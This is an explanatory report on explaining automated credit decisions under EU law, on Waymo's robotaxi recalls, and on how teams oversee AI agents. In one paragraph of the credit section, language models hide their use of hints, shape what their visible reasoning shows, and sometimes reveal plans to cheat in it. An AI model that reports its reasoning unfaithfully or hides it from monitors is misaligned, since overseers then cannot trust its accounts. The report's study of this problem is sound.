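In October 2026, Germany's highest civil court decided four cases about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and weighed the ratings against each other, but only if the score decided whether a business would deal with the person. SCHUFA still won its appeals, and a court in Dresden must hear all four cases again, according to *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (ntv, 2026).

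The German judges also doubted whether the right covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. An explanation of that score would have the same weakness as the explanation CK received, since it would describe a number no lender had used.

### What explanation methods can and cannot show

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change that would have reversed a decision. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) gives the example of a person who would have received a loan if they had asked for $16,000 less. Such an explanation is short, needs no mathematics and can show the applicant what to do next.

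Several counterfactuals can be true at once, however. Suppose a lender accepts applicants who score at least 60 under this rule:

score = 40 + 3 × years at current address + 20 if there are no missed payments

An applicant with four years at her address and one missed payment scores 52. She would have scored 61 after seven years at the address, or 72 without the missed payment. Suppose the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name. The lender could accurately give either fact as a reason for the score. If it mentions the payment, she can spot the mistake, but if it mentions only her address, she may wait three years for no reason. A lender should therefore disclose every fact that counted substantially against an applicant, not just the most convenient one.

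*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) describes other methods for models that are too complex to read directly. *Feature importance* attributes a share of the decision to each input, such as 40% of a refusal to the applicant's age. These figures help a developer check whether a model relies on something it shouldn't, and they can also help an applicant argue that a lender discriminated.

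But the shares are easy to misread. Suppose a model refuses only people who are under 25 and have also moved house in the past year. SHAP, a common method, adds the facts in every possible order and averages the effect of each. If the comparison is with an older applicant who hasn't moved, SHAP would give each fact 50% of the responsibility, because the refusal appears only once both facts have been added, and each is added second in half of the orders. An applicant might conclude that staying at the same address for a year would get her halfway to acceptance, when that alone would be enough.

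Another method, LIME, runs the complex model on many altered versions of an application and fits a simpler model, called a *surrogate*, to the results. The explanation describes the surrogate. If the surrogate agrees with the real model on only 90% of the altered applications, it can't fully explain how the real model decides. An explanation that doesn't match the real cause of an output is *unfaithful*. A lender can reduce this risk by using a model simple enough for people to read, such as the scoring rule above, if it is accurate enough.

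Even a faithful explanation doesn't show whether the decision was right. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports that researchers in Germany have shown this mathematically for the most popular explanation methods. An explanation can show that a missed payment lowered a score, but nothing inside the model shows whose payment it was.

Górski concludes that technical explanations can become a "regulatory fiction", in which companies formally comply but applicants learn nothing useful. He argues that lenders should instead have to *justify* decisions with legally acceptable reasons. An applicant can dispute "your income doesn't cover the payments", whereas "age contributed 40%" may only puzzle her. However, a lender could write a respectable justification after the fact for a refusal that had another cause. The Court guards against this by insisting on what the company "actually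 applied". An applicant therefore needs to know both the real cause of the refusal and the lender's legal basis for relying on it.

Language models pose a similar problem, because many write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers may assume that this reasoning produced the answer. In 2025 experiments, researchers put hints in questions, and models often used a hint without mentioning it. Tests in 2026 found that newer models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning and are better at controlling what that reasoning shows when asked to. More capable models may write more fluent explanations that are no more faithful. Visible reasoning is still worth monitoring, since it sometimes reveals a mistake or a plan to cheat. But a lender that sent it to an applicant as the reason for a refusal might be sending text as unreliable as the PocketOS agent's "confession".

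### Reviewing the whole decision

Cobbe and colleagues argue that explanations of models miss many of the places where decisions go wrong. They take their alternative from English administrative law, where courts generally ask whether a public body made a decision properly, not whether they agree with the outcome. Officials must, for example, consider all relevant information and nothing irrelevant. A reviewer could apply this test to CK's refusal by asking why sex or address was a factor, without knowing how the software combined them.

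The framework divides an automated decision into four stages and twelve steps. Applied to CK's refusal, with training and testing combined, it would call for records like these:

| Stage | Step | Question | Record that would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Problem definition | Why did a €10 contract need a credit check? | The operator's aims and reasons |
| | Impact assessment | Had anyone considered people whom the system would wrongly refuse? | The assessment and any changes that followed |
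| | Procurement | Could the operator inspect Dun & Bradstreet's work? | The contract and its audit terms |
| Model building | Data collection | Where did the data come from? | The source and date of each item |
| | Pre-processing | What were address and sex supposed to indicate? | Reasons for choosing each factor, and rules for filling gaps |
| | Training and testing | How often did the score misjudge people who would have paid? | Method, weights and error rates for different groups |
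| Decision-making | Deployment | Which version was running, and what were staff supposed to do with a low score? | Version history and staff instructions |
| | Use | Which score did the operator receive for CK, and did a person consider it? | A log of inputs, score, version, time, cut-off and any human decision |
| | Consequences | Did the same score affect CK elsewhere? | A list of the companies that received it |
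| Investigation | Audit | Had other customers received contradictory scores? | Audit findings and repairs |
| | Disclosure | How did Dun & Bradstreet prepare its answer to CK? | A copy of the answer and the data behind it |

The log of the system's use would be the most helpful record for explaining the contradiction in CK's case. Dun & Bradstreet may have given the operator a different score from the one it showed her, or her data may have changed in between. The operator may also have set its cut-off so high that even a good score failed. A log of the score, time, version and cut-off would show which of these happened, without any explanation of the formula. If the cut-off was the cause, CK would not have learned why the operator refused her even from a perfect explanation of the score.

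The log has to record what happened, even when that differs from the prescribed procedure. An operator's manual might require an employee to consider every refusal, while the log shows that one employee confirmed 300 of them in an hour.

Some of the other records matter long before anyone complains. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a European Commission method for assessing how an AI system might affect people's rights. The method rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four levels and doesn't average the ratings, so low risks to some rights can't hide a grave risk to another.

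Cobbe and colleagues want records that are relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will use them. A data protection authority might want the full formula and test results, while CK needs a one-paragraph explanation. Keeping every possible record of credit decisions would endanger the privacy of everyone in the archive, and investigators might struggle to find the few entries they needed.

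Record-keeping can also change how people work. *Accountability Capture* (2025) argues that these effects can be good or bad and that organisations may need to manage them. Brandes cites research in which most respondents who had noticed a change considered it positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing of records, put events in favourable categories or falsified entries. If an operator judged its staff by how often their logs showed a careful review, some would probably log careful reviews they had not done.

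Cobbe and colleagues also object that explanations make individuals responsible for understanding and challenging the systems used to assess them. This is fair, since most people who are refused a phone contract will never read about credit models. But reviewing the process can't fully replace explaining the decision to the person affected. CK may be the only one who would recognise that an address is out of date or a debt is someone else's, and she can't point out the error unless somebody tells her that the information affected the decision.

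### Contesting and correcting the result

CK might learn from an explanation that a missed payment lowered her score, and from a review of the records that the missed payment came from another person's file. To get the contract, she would still need Dun & Bradstreet to delete the entry, recalculate the score and tell the operator, and the operator to reconsider. Her years of litigation were only about the explanation. The Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the dispute itself to national courts, so its ruling did not order anyone to reverse the refusal.

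The GDPR gives people separate rights to have inaccurate data corrected and, for many fully automated decisions, to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. The division of work between the two companies could have left a gap, with Dun & Bradstreet arguing that it only calculated a score and the operator blaming the score. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a 2023 ruling about SCHUFA closed much of this gap by treating the score as an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it.

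According to SmarterArticles, new EU consumer credit rules give borrowers stronger rights from November 20, 2026. Whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for human intervention, an explanation, and a review of both the assessment and the decision, so a lender can't avoid these duties by having an employee approve the software's answer. The rules are for credit agreements, though, and an ordinary phone contract like CK's would probably not count as one.

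Human intervention is useful only if the reviewer has more information than the applicant had. An employee who sees only a low score will probably confirm it, especially given the automation bias found among radiologists. The employee needs the underlying data, any evidence the applicant has sent and the authority to overrule the software.

Individual complaints are also a poor way to prevent a fault from recurring. If a database error attaches strangers' debts to 1,000 people and five of them complain, correcting those five scores leaves 995 wrong. The company has to treat a successful complaint as a sign of a possible wider fault, search for other people with the same problem and add such cases to its tests.

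Better models would reduce the number of people who need these rights. If a lender handles a million applications a year and wrongly refuses 1% of applicants, a model that cut the rate to 0.1% would spare 9,000 people. That may do more good than any explanation. But the remaining 1,000 would need a remedy just as much, and might find it harder to get, because staff have more reason to trust a system that is nearly always right. A better model also can't reliably detect when a plausible debt in its input belongs to somebody else.

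### The AI Act's separate duties

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as *high-risk*, except for those that detect fraud. Its rules for high-risk systems of this kind were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amending regulation postponed them to December 2, 2027. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* confirms that the amendment took effect on July 27, six days before the original deadline. A formula written entirely by people may fall outside the Act's definition of AI, so it is unclear whether the Act would have covered the software that assessed CK.

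Logging, human oversight and accuracy are separate duties under the Act, and a lender could fulfil one while failing at another.

**Logging** means the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes the Act's reasons for requiring records, which include tracing what systems did and monitoring them after release. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) turns record-keeping into practical checks of whether logs exist, whether an earlier state of the system can be reproduced from version records, whether the origins of models and data can be traced, and whether the company has rules for keeping and deleting records. Such rules limit the conflict with privacy law, which requires companies to keep only the personal data they need.

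**Human oversight** means that people must be able to understand the system's output, intervene and override it. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) warns that a log can satisfy the wording of the logging duty and still be useless for oversight. A log with only a time and a score would help a supervisor no more than the entry "refund approved" helped the refund shop's accountant. The Act requires a lender to arrange this oversight whether or not anyone complains, while an applicant uses the separate GDPR right to human intervention to have a person look at one particular decision.

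**Accuracy** must be appropriate to the system's purpose, and performance must stay consistent over its lifetime. This duty applies to the system as a whole, so a credit model could meet it and still be wrong about CK. It is also separate from record-keeping, since an inaccurate model could have excellent logs. An accuracy test can show how many people a lender is likely to misjudge, but the lender needs the other records to identify them.

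The Act also includes a right to an explanation of the role of an AI system in a decision and the main elements of that decision. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right. Górski therefore considers the consumer credit rules more important for borrowers.

Agents will make the logging duty harder to fulfil. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that when several agents contribute to a decision, no single log contains all of it. One agent might collect an applicant's records, a second might summarise them and a third might decide. If the second left out the date of a debt that the applicant had since repaid, the third agent's log would show a sensible decision based on the summary. To find the error, an investigator would have to trace the decision back through the second agent's work to the original records, so the lender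 needs a shared case number and compatible logs before the agents start making decisions.

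## Waymo's robotaxis: field monitoring, recalls and restricted operation

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses records from thousands of cars to find faults that all of them share, whereas a lender's logs help an investigator find out what went wrong in one decision. Waymo reports that its cars have far fewer crashes than human drivers. But in November 2026 California barred them from driving themselves on freeways because they kept entering construction zones.

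### The safety record and how Waymo calculates it

Waymo reports that its cars drove more than 270 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Over that distance they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or worse.

To make the comparison, Waymo takes the average rate at which people crash in the areas where it operates and applies it to the distance its own cars drove. It counts every crash its cars were in, whoever was at fault:

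reduction = 1 − Waymo's crashes ÷ (human crash rate × Waymo's miles)

Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. If that is an 82% reduction, human drivers would have had about 1,025 and Waymo's cars had about 185. For serious injuries the difference is 55, which implies about 58 expected crashes and only 3 actual ones. Two more serious-injury crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to about 91%, so the exact percentage is uncertain, though the reduction is clearly large.

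Human crash rates are hard to measure because people often don't report minor crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, therefore counted only crashes that would probably have led to a police report. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, it judged that only 22% of 736 crashes involving several companies' self-driving cars met this standard. Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.3 per million miles. The institute found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, which makes the company's own claim more credible.

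Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. One possible gap is freeway driving. An earlier version of Waymo's safety statistics compared its cars with people driving on surface streets (roads other than freeways). If Waymo still uses that benchmark, the 82% figure doesn't show how its cars compare with people on freeways.

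The statistics also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. A car that illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone adds to Waymo's miles but not to its crashes, so it slightly lowers the company's crash rate. The Princeton study found the same weakness in benchmarks that give full marks to an agent even when it skips an identity check.

### The school-bus regression

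US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side. Starting in September 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on too soon.

Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Manufacturers file this form with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, when they recall a product. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove off to clear the way.

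The older feature had not caused this behaviour before, and the new predictions may even have been better in general, but together they produced a regression. A change to one of the software's skills made the cars less safe around children, which counts against the view that capability is enough.

Waymo's *field monitoring*, its checks on what cars do in service, found the first known event, on September 22. NHTSA began its first investigation in October, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going around a stopped bus (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026).

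In October, Waymo's engineers investigated why cars were passing school buses more often and found the cause. On October 30, a safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. Waymo tested it and installed it in stages between November 5 and November 17, which was 56 days after the first known event. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

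The last citation was on November 14, while Waymo was still installing the update. A gradual rollout limits the damage if a correction is faulty, but it leaves some cars with the old fault for longer.

### Whether the school-bus fix held

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query* (an investigation into whether a recall solved the problem) covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the fix. According to Bot Mutiny, Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March.

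NHTSA's finding suggests that the fix didn't end the behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the fix helped. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the correction, and nearly a year passed between the correction and the query. If the cars had passed buses illegally 20 times in the two months before the fix and 30 times in the ten months after it, 60% of the incidents would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate had fallen from 10 to 3.

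Waymo's reply is also weaker than it sounds, because several of the months without a citation fell during the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A violation leads to a citation only if somebody sees and reports it.

The two sides may also be counting different things. When NHTSA demanded information from Waymo in its first investigation, it asked about cars that passed a bus as it began to extend its stop arm, while it loaded or unloaded passengers, or as it finished. It also asked for any allegations of such behaviour that Waymo knew of. That definition will produce a much larger count than citations will, and neither count is a rate.

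### Construction zones on freeways

On April 11, 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a planned construction zone on a freeway. Five more cars did the same on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving, improved how its cars handled closures, and then lifted the restriction. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed lanes.

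According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The school-bus fault was similar to the second cause. In both, the software followed a sensible rule, such as keeping out of a bus's way, when a more important rule should have overridden it.

Waymo took its cars off freeways again on May 19 and recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed a car that might already be in one. Waymo began installing it on June 16, started returning cars to freeways on June 25, and finished the installation on June 29.

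That fix did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and reported no collisions or injuries.

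On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's permit, calling its driverless freeway operation "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order became public on November 17. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, although the order applied only in California. It had offered them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Rides on other roads continued.

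Waymo filed two recalls on November 19, each for 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) explains that the other followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

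| Recall | Vehicles | How the fault came to light | Correction | Whether it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Field monitoring, then a rise in such events | New software by November 17, 2025 | NHTSA is investigating, and most incidents it identified came afterwards |
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Cars entered zones on April 11, April 19 and May 18 | Freeway restriction, then new software by June 29 | No, at least 11 further incidents by November 9 |
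| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Those 11 incidents | Freeway restriction, with no software fix as of November 30 | The restriction removes the risk while it lasts |
| Officers directing traffic, November 2026 | 4,488 | A collision | New software by November 6 | Too early to judge |

### Updating the whole fleet

Waymo owns all its driverless cars and knows which software each one runs, so it can correct every car itself, whereas a company that sells cars to the public has to find the owners and persuade them to act. Waymo's school-bus update took 12 days and its construction-zone update took 13.

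Shared software also spreads mistakes. A human driver who misreads a row of traffic cones takes only one car into the closure, but seven Waymo cars made that mistake on May 18. The August 2025 release introduced the school-bus fault across the entire fleet. A single bad release can change how thousands of cars behave, so Waymo needs better testing and monitoring than its low crash rate alone might suggest.

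### Restricting where the cars drive

A company can also narrow a system's operating envelope, the conditions in which it allows the system to work. This is often the fastest correction, because engineers need to know where a fault occurs but not why. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* describes an empty Waymo car that encountered a flooded stretch of road too deep to cross in April 2026. According to NHTSA, every affected car had tighter limits on driving in bad weather and updated maps by the same day. A permanent remedy was still in development.

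A restriction usually has to cover more situations than the fault affects. Waymo's software could not reliably recognise closed lanes, so a rule to avoid them would have failed. A ban on freeway driving works because freeways are on the map, but passengers also lose all the freeway trips on which nothing would have gone wrong.

This method works poorly for some faults. School buses can stop on almost any residential street, so Waymo could avoid them only by withdrawing from large parts of a city at the start and end of the school day. The refund shop from earlier examples can restrict its agent more easily. If the agent mishandles orders above $500, the shop can send those orders to employees until it finds the cause.

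A restriction also has to stay in place until there is good evidence that the fault is fixed. In spring 2026, Waymo lifted its first freeway restriction after changing how its cars handled closures, and within a month of the Phoenix incidents, seven cars had entered another construction zone. Waymo lifted the second restriction after introducing new software, and more incidents followed in the autumn.

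### Remote assistance

In *remote assistance*, off-site staff help a car that is in difficulty. Waymo's June remedy allowed more remote assistance when a car entered a freeway construction zone. This is useful for getting a car out of the zone but can do less to keep one from entering, because a car at 65 miles an hour travels more than 900 feet in the ten seconds a person might need to understand the scene and respond.

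Human assistance also works only if somebody knows that the car needs it. The May incidents happened partly because cars failed to recognise the construction zone, and that fault would not trigger a request for help. Human reviewers of AI-written code face a similar problem when errors look normal. Separate signals, such as a list of planned closures or a passenger's call, can alert staff even if the driving software does not.

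### What a recall adds when the fault is already fixed

Waymo finished the school-bus update more than three weeks before it filed that recall, and corrected its vehicles' response to traffic officers 13 days before filing. A recall may seem like paperwork when the fix is already in place and no owner has to do anything.

A recall is useful because it makes the company state publicly what the defect was, how many vehicles had it and what the remedy does. The regulator can later check those statements. In its query about school buses, NHTSA started from the completion date Waymo gave, November 17, 2025, and asked why cars were still passing buses afterwards. When Waymo recalled its cars over flooded roads before it had a finished remedy, NHTSA required an amended report describing one. OpenAI and Anthropic published useful accounts of their faulty updates, but they chose what to disclose,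 and no outside body kept their cases open until the remedy had worked.

But NHTSA does not approve a remedy before the company installs it, and its query came almost a year after the school-bus update. California acted faster because it controls the permit. Before the cars return to freeways, the state wants evidence that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter reports that the department has given no timetable.

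California has also changed what companies must report. For years, companies testing self-driving cars filed annual counts of *disengagements*, times when a car left autonomous mode, for instance because its test driver took over. Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* describes a revised proposal to replace these counts with reports of failures in the driving system, monthly for companies testing driverless cars and quarterly for those with a deployment permit. According to Automotive Fleet, the rules California adopted also set standards for remote staff and let officials close an area to driverless cars during an emergency, so officials can restrict operation without waiting for the company.

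### The argument against barring a safer driver

If human drivers have more than five times as many injury crashes per mile as Waymo's cars, taking those cars off freeways could cause injuries, because some passengers will drive themselves or hire a human driver instead. Regulators who react only to visible failures may overlook those extra crashes.

This is a serious objection to banning the cars altogether, but a weaker one to California's order, which left them on ordinary streets, where most of the evidence for their safety probably comes from. A car at speed in a construction zone could also hit several workers at once, and the workers, unlike the passengers, never chose to ride with Waymo. Such a crash could be rare enough to be missing from 270 million miles of data, just as the refund agent's usual $60 errors did not show that a $400,000 payment was possible.

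The order would be harder to defend if it stayed in place after Waymo had good evidence of a fix. Collecting that evidence may be slow, because the restriction covers driverless testing on freeways as well as paid rides, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). Waymo can still test on freeways with trained specialists on board.

### Failures per mile

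Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones at least 13 times in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, and had 11 closed-lane incidents in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. These totals alone don't show whether the June fix worked, because the distance the cars drove on freeways may have changed. The rate fell by nearly 80% if they drove four times as far in the autumn, but rose if they drove half as far.

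The missing quantity is *exposure*, the amount of activity in which a failure could have occurred. Dividing the number of failures by exposure gives the failure rate. Exposure for a taxi is usually measured in miles, although the number of closures a car encountered would be a better measure for this fault.

Pan and colleagues show how much this matters with old data from California, where four companies recorded 479 disengagements between December 2017 and November 2019. These figures describe early test cars and say nothing about the safety of today's fleets, but the method is still current. For each company, the researchers fitted this model:

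expected disengagements in a month = miles driven × e^(a + b × month)

Here *a* sets the company's starting rate and *b* is its trend. A negative *b* means the cars disengaged less often per mile over time.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Trend (b) | Adjusted standard error | Change in rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −0.021 | 0.016 | −2.1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −0.072 | 0.012 | −7.0% |
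| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −0.146 | 0.042 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.008 | 0.023 | +0.8% |

Waymo had the lowest rate of disengagements per mile, and Zoox's rate was seven times as high. Waymo still had the most disengagements in total, nearly four times as many as Zoox, because its cars drove about 2.7 million miles, compared with roughly 100,000 for Zoox.

### Clustered failures

It is unclear from the data whether Waymo's rate fell over the two years. The apparent decline was 2.1% a month, which would add up to almost 40% over the period.

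The usual starting point for such counts is a *Poisson model*, which assumes that events happen independently. Under that assumption, the standard error of Waymo's trend is 0.011. The trend is 1.9 times as large, just short of the factor of about two that researchers usually require.

But Waymo's monthly totals varied about twice as much as independent events would, which statisticians call *overdispersion*. The exact ratio was 2.03, and Pan and colleagues allowed for it by multiplying the standard error by the ratio's square root:

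0.011 × √2.03 ≈ 0.016

The trend is now only 1.3 times its standard error, and the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 5% a month to a rise of about 1%. In such a case, Pan and colleagues advise continuing to monitor rather than reporting progress. For Cruise and Pony AI, the improvement remains clear after the same adjustment.

Thirteen Waymo cars entered construction zones in April and May 2026. The incidents were clustered on three dates, and the cars on each date were in the same metropolitan area. For some purposes they are closer to three failures than 13, and an analyst who treated them as 13 independent failures would be too confident in any trend.

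The adjustment widens the uncertainty but doesn't identify its cause. Pan and colleagues suggest that events may cluster in certain months, or that the mix of cars or routes may have changed. They also warn that disengagement counts depend on human judgement and leave out dangerous behaviour when nobody takes over. Waymo will face this problem again if it tests its freeway fix with specialists at the wheel, because when a specialist brakes before a closure, nobody can see whether the car would have entered it.

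A fleet must drive enough miles without a failure to show that its failure rate is low. If failures are independent and the fleet drives *n* miles without one, the true rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For example, if cars used to enter closed lanes once per million freeway miles, they would have to drive about 3 million freeway miles without doing so to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. They would have to drive farther if incidents come in clusters.

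### The records that agents would need

Pan and colleagues argue that the same analysis would work for AI agents if companies kept suitable records. Published collections of agent failures help a team find cases like its own, but they don't say how much work the agents did without failing, so they can't give a rate. The refund shop could keep records like these:

| Record | Robotaxi | Refund agent |
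|---|---|---|
| Failure, defined in advance | Entering a closed lane | Paying the wrong amount or the wrong person |
| Exposure | Miles driven or closures met | Requests handled, tool calls or hours of work |
| Version | Driving software | Model, prompt, policy, tools and memory settings |
| Conditions | City, type of road and weather | Type of request and size of order |
| Human action | Takeover or remote assistance | Approval, correction or refusal |
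| Severity | Near miss, damage or injury | Amount lost and amount recovered |
| Repair | When each car received the update | When the fix took effect, and for which requests |

Suppose the agent sends 40 wrong refunds in 8,000 requests in September and 50 in 15,000 in October. The error rate fell from 5 to 3.3 per 1,000 requests, though the shop's manager might conclude from the counts alone that the agent is getting worse. With so few errors, the fall is only 1.9 times its standard error, which is weak evidence of improvement. The evidence is weaker still if ten of the September errors came from one misread policy page.

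Rare failures are harder to measure in agents because developers change agents often. A company that edits its prompt every week may never handle enough requests with one version to measure how often a rare failure occurs. Pan and colleagues recommend treating every change as a repair and comparing the failure rate before and after it. To do that, the company has to log the version with each request, including the thousands that succeed.

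## A survey of teams running AI agents: what they trade for reliability

Companies that run AI agents rarely publish failure rates as Waymo does, so much of the evidence on how they keep agents reliable comes from asking the people who build them. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025 for *Measuring Agents in Production*. They found that most teams let an agent take only a few steps before a person intervenes, and most have people check its work. The Princeton study cites the survey as evidence of a gap between agents' benchmark scores and their results in use.

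### What the teams reported

The main results cover 86 systems that respondents described as being in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, so each headline figure comes from fewer people than that:

| Finding | Answers | What the question asked |
|---|---|---|
| 68% of agents run at most ten steps before a person steps in | 60 | How many steps can the system run before it needs user input? |
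| 74% of teams use human evaluation | 31 | Which methods give you confidence in the output? (Several answers allowed) |
| 38% put "core technical performance" first | 29 | Which category matters most for further development and deployment? |

The first figure is the best supported. If the 60 respondents were a random sample, the true share would probably be between 56% and 79%. Forty-seven percent of the agents could take no more than four steps.

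Of the 31 teams, 23 (74%) use human checks. The paper's abstract says these teams "depend primarily on human evaluation", but the answers don't show how many rely on human checks most, because respondents could choose several methods. About half of the respondents also had a language model judge the output.

The evidence that reliability is the hardest problem is even weaker. It comes from 11 of 29 people, who ranked a category that combines reliability with scalability, response time and computing resources. They ranked it by importance, which is not quite the same as difficulty. The interviews are better evidence, because many teams described specific problems, such as tests that covered too little and errors that multiplied as tasks became more complex.

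A larger survey, LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, had similar results. In late 2025, 32% of its 1,340 respondents named quality as the main barrier to putting agents into production, and 20% named slow responses. LangChain, which sells software for building and testing agents, counted an agent's tone as part of quality, along with its accuracy and consistency.

The interviewed teams also get useful work from agents they don't fully trust by limiting what the agents can do or affect. Sixteen of the 20 teams set out the sequence of tasks in advance. Six give their agents read-only access, as Amazon does with its Kiro triage agent, and three run them in a *sandbox*, a separate environment where mistakes can't reach live systems.

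### What the survey cannot show

A survey like this can't show that step limits or human checks make agents more reliable. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues did not measure failure rates, and they concentrated on systems that had reached users, so those results would leave out teams whose agents failed despite the same precautions. In the full sample, teams allowed prototypes more steps than deployed agents, which the researchers interpret as teams tightening control before release. That is plausible, but they did not follow individual systems over time, and the prototypes may have had different jobs.

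The respondents aren't a representative sample. The researchers found them through agent-building events, an online course and professional networks, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The researchers advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They are working on direct audits of deployed systems, which could reveal differences between what teams report and what their agents do.

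### Longer runs in 2026

The version of the survey presented at ICML in 2026 still uses the 2025 answers. More recent evidence comes mainly from coding agents, where the situation has changed.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The longest one in a thousand runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between autumn 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. New users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of runs compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble.

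In August 2026, Anthropic made that arrangement the default for many of its customers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that reads each action, lets safe ones proceed and blocks risky ones. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses auto mode for research agents that work overnight and return finished code for review in the morning.

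*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Only 53% gave agents high autonomy for testing, the activity where they granted the most freedom, and 57% said they watched the output and intervened when necessary. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities explained only 2%. This suggests that many teams have no shared rule for how much freedom to give an agent.

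There is less evidence of change outside software. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) cites a survey by Dynatrace, a monitoring company, which found that people verified 69% of the decisions made by agents in large enterprises. An insurer's agent may therefore work much as it did in 2025, even though programmers let their agents run unattended for an hour.

### Autonomy against approval steps

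Approvals limit how far a mistake can spread, but they make the agent wait. Suppose an agent needs 100 steps to move a company's customer records to a new system and stops for approval after every ten. If an employee takes 15 minutes to respond each time, the nine pauses before the work is finished add more than two hours.

Removing those pauses means that each step has to be more reliable. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) gives the basic arithmetic:

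chance that the whole task succeeds = (chance that each step succeeds)^(number of steps)

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a ten-step task about 90% of the time, but a 100-step task only 37% of the time. To complete the longer task 90% of the time, it would need to get 99.9% of its steps right. These figures assume that steps fail independently and that failed steps are never corrected. An agent that corrects its own mistakes will do better, and one whose early mistakes cause later ones may do worse.

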